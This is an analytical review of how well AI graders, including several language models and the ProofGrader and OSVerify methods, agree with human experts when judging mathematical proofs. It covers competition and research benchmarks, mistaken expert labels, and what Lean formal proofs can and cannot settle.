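Each QEDBench problem has two rubrics. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and obvious implicit steps. The course rubric is stricter and penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. Switching GPT-5.2 Pro from the expert rubric to the course rubric lowered its correlation with the experts' marks only from 0.69 to 0.67 and raised its average error from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that rubrics have little effect on AI judges and that improving the prompts brings diminishing returns.

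The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the experts marked the proofs only under the expert rubric. Suppose 10 of 100 proofs are valid but use a theorem the course rubric forbids. A perfect judge would agree with the experts on all 100 under the expert rubric, but on only 90 under the course rubric, because it would correctly fail the other 10. A judge that ignored the change of rubric would still agree on all 100. A small drop in agreement therefore doesn't show how well a judge followed the new instructions.

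Changes in the judges' own verdicts are more informative, and all the judges became stricter, as expected. GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, while its harshness rate rose from about 9% to 11%. DeepSeek-V3's leniency rate fell from 39.6% to 35.1%, and its harshness rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%. Even Llama 4 Maverick became slightly stricter. Some of the extra "harshness" may have been correct under the course rubric, but determining how much would require expert marks under the same rules.

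The judges may also have had little reason to change their marks. In one published pair of rubrics, for a problem about paths in a graph, both versions require the same sets of reachable vertices, the same induction and the same counting argument. The course version mainly adds a list of forbidden tools, so a proof that uses none of them should get about the same mark under either version.

QEDBench shows only that adding a rule against advanced theorems modestly changes the judges' verdicts. Other experiments suggest that a grader's instructions matter more than this. When Ma and colleagues tried different marking schemes with o3, its agreement within one point fell from 76.5% to about 70%. The AI judge in Beesetty's study agreed with people much more once it had the same instructions they did.

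### Flawed proofs that AI graders accept

Pandit and colleagues compared the Hard2Verify experts' comments with Seed-OSS-36B's verdicts on several Olympiad problems. The model repeatedly accepted claims that were only partly proved.

In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as the same polynomial and matched their coefficients. The step is invalid because, for example, 2x and x + 1 are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. The expert rejected the step, while the critic accepted it and didn't mention the generalisation from one point.

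In another, Claude Sonnet 4 had to handle every number α that is not an even integer. It claimed that every such number is an odd integer plus a fraction between 2/3 and 1, and considered only that case. The claim is false for 2.2, for example. The expert pointed out that the proof ignored even integers plus a small fraction, but the critic again accepted the step.

The same proof relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem, by which the fractional parts of α, 2α, 3α and so on spread evenly between 0 and 1 when α is irrational. This holds in the long run, so using it to find a particular multiple takes an estimate. The expert wanted that estimate and the choice of n stated in the proof, but the critic didn't flag their absence. These examples come from one fairly strong open critic, so they illustrate the leniency found across Hard2Verify's critics but don't show how common each error is.

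ProofGrader makes similar mistakes even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its mark was more than one point too high on 10.8% of proofs and more than one point too low on 12.2%. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which at least two of ProofGrader's five runs differed from the expert mark by two points or more.

Some overrated proofs had the structure the marking scheme required, with the right lemmas and a final condition, but a false central claim. In one, o3 rewrote a key condition so that a range of number pairs seemed to satisfy it when they didn't. In another, DeepSeek-R1 based its whole argument on the claim that a certain function was never negative, although simple counterexamples exist. ProofGrader tended to treat such errors as missing justification and still gave partial credit.

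ProofGrader could also overrate proofs written in technical language. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted a 2023 problem with an elaborate argument that assigned heights to points. The proof depended on its paths not crossing and its ordering being consistent, but Gemini checked neither. ProofGrader gave credit for the overall design and missed both omissions.

Polished writing influenced o3's grading more when o3 had no supporting documents. Given only a problem and its own proof, o3 called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points. When o3 also had the reference solution and marking scheme, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. In 80% of the 20 cases where o3's marks with and without these documents differed most, the proof looked sophisticated but had fundamental errors. These comparisons are between o3's own marks, so they don't show how often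 polish causes disagreement with experts.

One QEDBench problem concerns the dual of a plane graph, which has one vertex for each region of the original drawing and one edge for each original edge. The dual has as many regions as the original has vertices only if the original graph is connected. For example, two separate triangles have six vertices, but their dual has only five regions. None of the five models' proofs used connectedness, and the expert gave each 0.5. A Claude judge gave one of them 0.9 and praised the construction as mathematically sound.

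An AI judge can find an error and still score the proof differently from an expert. One QEDBench problem asks for a function that belongs to L^p but to no other L^q, meaning that the integral of |f|^q is finite only when q = p. GPT-5.2 Pro, acting as judge, identified that one model's function failed for every q below p, but still gave the attempt 0.5 for partial progress. Experts gave the attempts listed in the paper's appendix 0 and 0.25. The judge also failed the proof, so it and the experts disagreed about partial credit.

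### Sound proofs that AI graders reject

ProofGrader's low marks often come from applying a rule too literally. In one solution, DeepSeek-R1 wrote some incorrect equations, abandoned them, and started again with a valid argument. According to Ma and colleagues, experts mark the final argument, while ProofGrader marks everything on the page and can give nearly 0 to a proof that ends correctly. In another case, o3 mislabelled one point in a geometry proof, and ProofGrader treated all the later statements about angles and lines as unproved. ProofGrader can also penalise one error twice, by withholding points for the steps the error affects and then deducting more for a "major error".

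Experts sometimes penalize false starts too. One QEDBench expert gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's algebra proof a score of 0.25 because unfinished calculations and backtracking made it hard to follow. Whether an abandoned attempt counts as part of the proof is a matter of convention, as is how to judge steps that follow an error.

In some settings the AI grader is stricter overall. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 30 students' answers to a proof question with five linked parts in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built from OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer using the same rubric. The table shows how often each pair of graders chose the same level for solution quality.

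| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |

Disagreements between two assistants often arose because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found the same mistake but treated it as more serious. It also required skipped steps to be written out, even where the course allowed students to omit them, and sometimes marked an answer down because the approach differed from the instructor's solution.

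In the study by Mahinpei and colleagues, the model's agreement with the graduate assistants fell sharply only on part E, which accounts for 20 of their 49 disagreements. On part D, the model agreed with the graduate assistants almost as often as the undergraduates did. Without part E, the graduate assistants agreed with the model on 76% of marks and with the undergraduates on 85%. The researchers think agreement fell on later parts because those marks depend on how a grader treats earlier errors, but something specific to part E, such as an ambiguous line in its rubric, could explain much of the gap. The study covers one question and one small model from early 2025.

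The model's tendency to require detail was more useful in its written feedback. Another 13 assistants compared its comments with those of the human markers and often liked the model's comments on seriously flawed answers. They found its comments on correct answers too long, and one wrote, "Don't think additional explanations are required."

A grader with a reference solution can have particular trouble with unfamiliar methods, because it compares them with the reference. ProofGrader normally prompts o3 to give equal credit for valid alternatives to the steps in the marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the scheme strictly and penalise any departure, its marks went from matching the experts' on average to 0.30 points too low, and agreement within one point fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. The same strict prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement from 62.7% to 67.4%, because Gemini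 had been marking too generously. A stricter prompt can therefore correct a lenient grader's average mark while making the grader less fair to unusual proofs.

### False steps and missing justification

One way to classify a disagreement between a grader and an expert is to ask whether the proof could be repaired by adding text without changing any of its claims. If so, they disagree about how much justification the proof should include. If a claim has to change, at least one of them is wrong about the mathematics.

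In most of the clearest wrong passes, the grader accepted a false claim. Two polynomials that agree at one point need not be identical, and 2.2 doesn't fit the only case in Claude's proof, so extra explanation couldn't fix either step. A few lines giving the estimate would, however, answer the objection about Weyl's theorem. Most of the wrong fails also concern justification or convention, such as skipped steps, how serious a small mistake is, or whether a second attempt earns credit. Researchers choose cases to make a point, so the examples don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

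Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of disagreement it is without doing more mathematics. Gemini's height argument includes no proof that its paths don't cross. If they can cross, the proof fails; otherwise it needs another paragraph. Treating such a gap as minor is risky partly because a grader that assumes the missing piece exists will also pass proofs where it doesn't.

The QEDBench leniency rates mix the two kinds of disagreement. Under the general rubric, a proof that fails to explain a fact gets 0.9, a pass, and one with a small error gets 0.75, a fail. The experts didn't always keep to this distinction. In one algebra problem, three proofs got 0.75 partly because they didn't show that an isomorphism between two number fields leaves every rational number unchanged. This standard fact takes only a line or two to prove, because the isomorphism must send 1 to 1. An expert also gave 0.75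 to a proof that the polynomial rings Z[x] and R[x] are not isomorphic, but called it "basically correct". An AI judge that passed any of these proofs would count as lenient.

Some experts also enforced limits that weren't in the judges' instructions. One number theory problem seemed to require a proof without the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. An expert gave 0.25 and 0.5 to two proofs that assumed the theorem, because this "makes the question pointless". But the judges' prompt for the expert rubric allowed standard graduate-level theorems. Unless the problem's own rubric excluded the theorem, a judge could follow its instructions and still disagree with the expert. Weber's mathematicians disagreed in much the same way about whether a student could use an unstated theorem about primes.

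These examples may explain why AI graders look lenient in QEDBench and harsh in the teaching-assistant study. The teaching assistants accepted omissions that were normal in their course, while some QEDBench experts failed proofs for omitting standard facts. A grader whose standard lay between the two would seem harsh compared with the teaching assistants and lenient compared with those experts. The studies also used different models and very different proofs, so the difference in human standards is at most part of the explanation.

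A single proof can involve both kinds of disagreement. Gonzalez and colleagues cite an algebra problem as evidence that judges accept false statements. The judges' comments suggest that the problem was to prove that K[x, y]/(p) is an integral domain exactly when the polynomial p is irreducible. Here K[x, y] is the ring of polynomials in two variables over a field K, and an integral domain is a ring in which the product of two nonzero elements is never zero. The experts called the statement wrong and gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof 0, while GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.9.

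If the comments describe the problem accurately, the statement fails only when p = 0. The quotient is then K[x, y] itself, which is an integral domain, although 0 is not irreducible. GPT-5.2 Pro flagged that the proof hadn't dealt with constant values of p, including 0, but classified this as a minor gap. The disagreement with the experts on this point is about whether a reader may assume that p is not constant.

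The proof also falsely claimed that every ideal of K[x, y] has a single generator. The ideal of polynomials with no constant term needs two, such as x and y. The argument doesn't need the false claim, but GPT-5.2 Pro's comment doesn't mention the error, so the judge seems to have missed it as well as applying a looser standard.

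## Research proofs and mistaken expert labels

When an expert mislabels a step, an AI grader that judges it correctly is marked wrong. These mistakes are hard to detect in research mathematics, because only a few specialists may know a field well enough to check a proof. Several studies from 2026 compared AI graders with experts on research problems, and in some cases the experts' verdicts were questionable.

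### First Proof's referees

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. The first batch of problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI* reports that some of the solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) recruited 30 referees, three specialists for each of ten problems. Four AI systems produced 39 proofs, and two or three referees judged each proof without knowing which system had written it.

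The referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The organisers instructed them to treat an error or gap as minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix. Otherwise, the proof needed major revisions. Like a competition's marking scheme, this rule gave referees a standard for how large a gap they could tolerate.

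But the ratings also depended on citations and exposition. All three referees asked for minor revisions to one correct proof in computability theory because it failed to cite earlier work with similar arguments. Since "minor revisions" covers sound proofs as well as slightly flawed ones, it can't be used to label a proof as valid or invalid.

The editors combined the recommendations into one decision per proof and passed 17 of the 39. Their summaries describe a clear split among the referees on only two proofs. Referees were divided between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" on one, and between "major revisions" and rejection on the other, so neither split was over whether the proof should pass. This looks like much closer agreement than in ProcessBench, but the referees worked at the same meeting and could ask one another mathematical questions, so their reports weren't fully independent.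 Some proofs were also easy to reject. One quoted a "theorem" almost identical to the result it had to prove, and the paper it cited as the source doesn't contain that theorem.

The referees' verdicts on single steps were less reliable. In a geometry proof, one referee called a step unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a textbook formula in linear algebra. An AI grader that accepted the step would have been right to disagree with that referee.

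A proof about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) cited two sources for a central claim, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they spent a lot of time looking for a proof. A grader that called the claim true would not contradict the referees, even though the editors rejected the proof.

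A probability proof rested on a lemma that its cited sources don't contain. Even a weaker version of the lemma, with a non-strict inequality instead of a strict one, is a form of an open conjecture. The lack of support for this step was enough for the referees to reject the proof.

Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI systems often proved routine parts in detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Searching for such phrases catches only some of these gaps. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) judged from their own reading that eight proofs each had an unjustified premise, but their automated audit flagged only four of them.

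The third batch, released in October 2026, used a different rule. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a proof passed if its referees' average score for correctness was at least 0.5. A proof could therefore pass even if one referee scored it below 0.5, so the five systems' totals (9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 problems out of ten) may include proofs the referees disagreed on.

### The sixteen proofs with unanimous referees

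In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the second batch to test whether an AI grader finds the errors that referees reported. Abouzaid worked on both projects. The team left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. From the other three, it kept only proofs that the referees unanimously judged either seriously flawed or essentially flawless. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

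The table compares the 16 with the editors' decisions. The last column is inferred from the published counts, which match only if "seriously flawed" includes rejected proofs.

| Editors' decision | All four systems | The three systems kept | Among the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Minor revisions | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Major revisions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rejected | 19 | 10 | 10 |

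The filter kept all 13 failed proofs from the three systems, including the matroid proof its referees had disagreed about. It removed 13 of the 16 proofs that had passed. None of the proofs with small, repairable gaps remained, so the test can't show whether an AI grader judges such gaps the way referees do.

The team's method, pseudo-formalization, has a language model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks one module at a time and discards any objection that the original text already answers. In one run with this method, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors the referees had identified, compared with 54% when it read the whole proof at once. With either method, about three-quarters of the errors it reported matched one of the referees'. Repeated runs raised the share of errors found to 71% with pseudo-formalization but barely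 changed it when the model read the whole proof at once.

The gap between 66% and 54% is about three errors. If the 24 errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 66% would be roughly 47% to 82%, but errors in the same proof are probably not independent. The three correct proofs are even weaker evidence about false alarms. A grader that wrongly rejects half of all correct proofs would still accept all three one time in eight.

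GPT-5.5 also condensed the referees' reports into the list of 24 errors and later decided whether each reported error matched one on the list, which adds to the uncertainty. Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches it had accepted and upheld six. If a quarter of all the accepted matches were wrong, the method would have found about 50% of the errors instead of 66%. However, eight cases are too few for a reliable correction, and the baseline's score would probably fall too.

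One of the two wrong matches concerned the matroid proof. The other concerned a probability proof that cited a result that holds for *almost every* starting point but applied it to *every* starting point. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of errors as complete, so they count any other error the grader reports as a false alarm. But the referees' job was to recommend a decision, and a referee who has found a fatal error has little reason to list every other one. Some of the apparent false alarms could therefore be real errors.

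The result is modest evidence that checking a research proof in pieces helps a model find serious errors. It doesn't give a reliable rate of agreement with referees, and it can't show how the method handles proofs that referees disagree about.

### Rejecting invalid proofs while keeping valid ones

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, capped the share of valid proofs a grader may wrongly reject (the harshness rate) and measured the share of invalid proofs it can reject (the TNR). The table shows the TNR as a percentage, with the harshness rate capped at 5%. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

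| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, vote | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with training | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, one verdict | 0 | 66.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, vote | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

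A zero means that the grader's ordinary verdicts exceeded the cap, so it could comply only by passing every proof. OSVerify, the paper's own method, first proposes possible errors and then checks each one. Even its best version passed 38% of the invalid research proofs. The team chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a grader's ability, so stronger models might do better. But the cap applied to error rates on the test proofs themselves, and a threshold that meets it there might not meet it on new proofs.

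A tight cap also makes the result sensitive to mistaken labels. Suppose a test set has 20 proofs labelled valid, and one contains an error that the experts missed. A grader that correctly rejects this proof uses up the 5% allowance. It must then accept the other 19 to stay within the cap, and the looser threshold this requires may let more invalid proofs through.

### The Ramanujan Challenge

The Ramanujan Challenge was an open competition in July and August 2026, with two open conjectures and eight number theory problems whose solutions were unpublished. It drew 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used 137 submissions on the eight solved problems to test an AI grading pipeline.

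The pipeline runs the Python scripts and builds any formal proofs. It then has a language model summarise the written proof and the code separately, and checks the two summaries for conflicts. An AI grader then rates the proof and the code as "correct", "partial" or having "major issues". Three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) graded the submissions with and without the pipeline. The table shows their pooled verdicts. All rows except kappa are percentages, and the leniency rates are calculated from the published figures.

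| | Code, no pipeline | Code, pipeline | Written proofs, no pipeline | Written proofs, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdicts | 54.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| False passes, share of all verdicts | 23.6 | 11.7 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Leniency rate | 30 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Agreement if every verdict were the most common one | 54.2 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 39.4 |

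On code, the pipeline halved the false passes and raised agreement with people for all three models. Without the pipeline, agreement was low, exactly what a grader would get by calling every piece of code "partial".

On written proofs, the pipeline mainly made the graders stricter. They passed fewer flawed proofs, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%, and overall agreement fell slightly for every model.

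Some of the disagreement over code may come from different standards for what the code must do. Human reviewers called code "correct" only if it reproduced every step needed for a proof, and no submission met that standard without a formal proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Most of the AI graders' false passes were for code that reviewers had rated "partial". A grader might pass code because it runs properly and confirms a formula numerically, while a reviewer marks the same code down for leaving out part of the proof.

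The human labels are uncertain too. Only one person judged each part of a submission, so there is no rate of agreement between reviewers to compare with the 63.3%. Reviewers of written proofs and ordinary code also had AI summaries that listed possible problems, and they used Codex, an OpenAI assistant, to help check derivations. Sorani and colleagues say this did not replace a full review, but it could have moved the reviewers' verdicts closer to the pipeline's. That might explain part of the improvement on code, but reviewers of written proofs had the same kind of help and agreement there didn't rise.

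### How often the AI may be right in a dispute

The clearest way to find out whether the experts or the AI graders are right when they disagree would be to ask new experts, without telling them which verdict came from the AI. No study of proof grading seems to have done this. The closest substitute is Grayzel's re-marking of disputed proofs, in which GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts only slightly more often than with the panel of AI graders. But GPT-5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the panel.

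A rough estimate is possible if the rate of mistaken labels is known. Suppose the experts' verdicts are wrong on a share *e* of proofs, the AI's verdicts are right on a share *a*, and their mistakes are independent. Then

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

share of disputes in which the AI is right = ae / [ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)]

With 5% of the expert labels wrong, this gives:

| AI's true accuracy | Agreement with experts | Disputes in which the AI is right |
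|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

As AI graders improve, a larger share of their disagreements with these experts comes from mistaken expert labels. A grader that judged every proof correctly would agree with the experts only 95% of the time.

In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts on 89.3% of proofs. If about 5% of those verdicts were wrong, in line with the team's estimate, and GPT-5's mistakes were independent of the human graders' mistakes, GPT-5 judged about 94% of the proofs correctly and was right in about 44% of its disagreements with the graders. The 44% figure would be lower if GPT-5 and the graders tended to miss the same errors, because they would agree on the proofs they both misjudged.

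Several teams acknowledge that experts make mistakes but don't measure how often. Zheng and colleagues warn that ProcessBench may contain wrong labels even though its annotators had to agree. Luong and colleagues say that human graders of IMO-Bench proofs sometimes overlooked details.

Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers posted online between 2023 and 2025 whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors. Experts had thought each paper good enough to release. For one paper, the author reported that the proof of a lemma was wrong and said of the main result, "we do not know whether it is true". The AI grader in this test, GPT-5.4 mini with pseudo-formalization, still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. It also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real, because the known errors are only those that the authors found and disclosed.

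In an older example from code review, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead people who trusted it. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

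CriticGPT's record shows why an AI's objection to an accepted step is a reason to recheck the step, but not enough by itself to change the label. A blind test on proofs would have to rewrite the AI's and the expert's reasons in the same style, since experts may recognise AI prose. It should also include some steps on which the AI and the expert agreed, to look for errors that both missed.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

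A proof checker can sometimes settle whether a claim is true without relying on the expert or the AI grader. In Lean, a person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every inference. If the proof passes and contains no unproved assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms.

Lean also lets an author leave gaps, either by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof or by declaring a claim as an axiom. Sorani and colleagues found that none of the Ramanujan submissions with these placeholders contained correct code. A reviewer can search for the placeholders automatically, but must also check that the formal statement matches what the author intended.

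Suppose Mara owes 42 dollars and hands over a 20-dollar note, leaving her 22 dollars short. If a formal statement records both amounts as natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof that her change is 0 dollars, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0.

Mismatched statements also appeared in the Ramanujan Challenge. Reviewers examined four Lean solutions to one of the open conjectures. One was a correct and complete proof, one proved only partial results, and two did not formalise the theorem they were supposed to prove.

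A written proof may be wrong even when the accompanying formal proof is correct and proves the right statement. Among Ramanujan submissions with Lean code and no placeholders, 58% had correct code and 49% had a correct written proof. The published totals imply counts of 25 and 21 out of 43, so at least four submissions had correct Lean code but a written proof that the reviewer didn't rate as correct. The formal proof may use a different argument or fill a gap in the written one.

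A formal check can therefore show that a disputed claim is true, but not that the written argument justified it. If someone proved the claim about matroids in Lean, the referees would know that it is true, but the AI's proof would still have the wrong citations and no argument for the claim. For much current research, even that check isn't yet practical. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries don't cover enough of modern mathematics, and that formalising a research result can take months or years.

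The argument that Weber's mathematicians disagreed about would be easy to formalise, because the theorem the student left out is already in Lean's mathematical library. A formal proof could cite the theorem and pass Lean's check, but that wouldn't settle whether the student was entitled to omit it.
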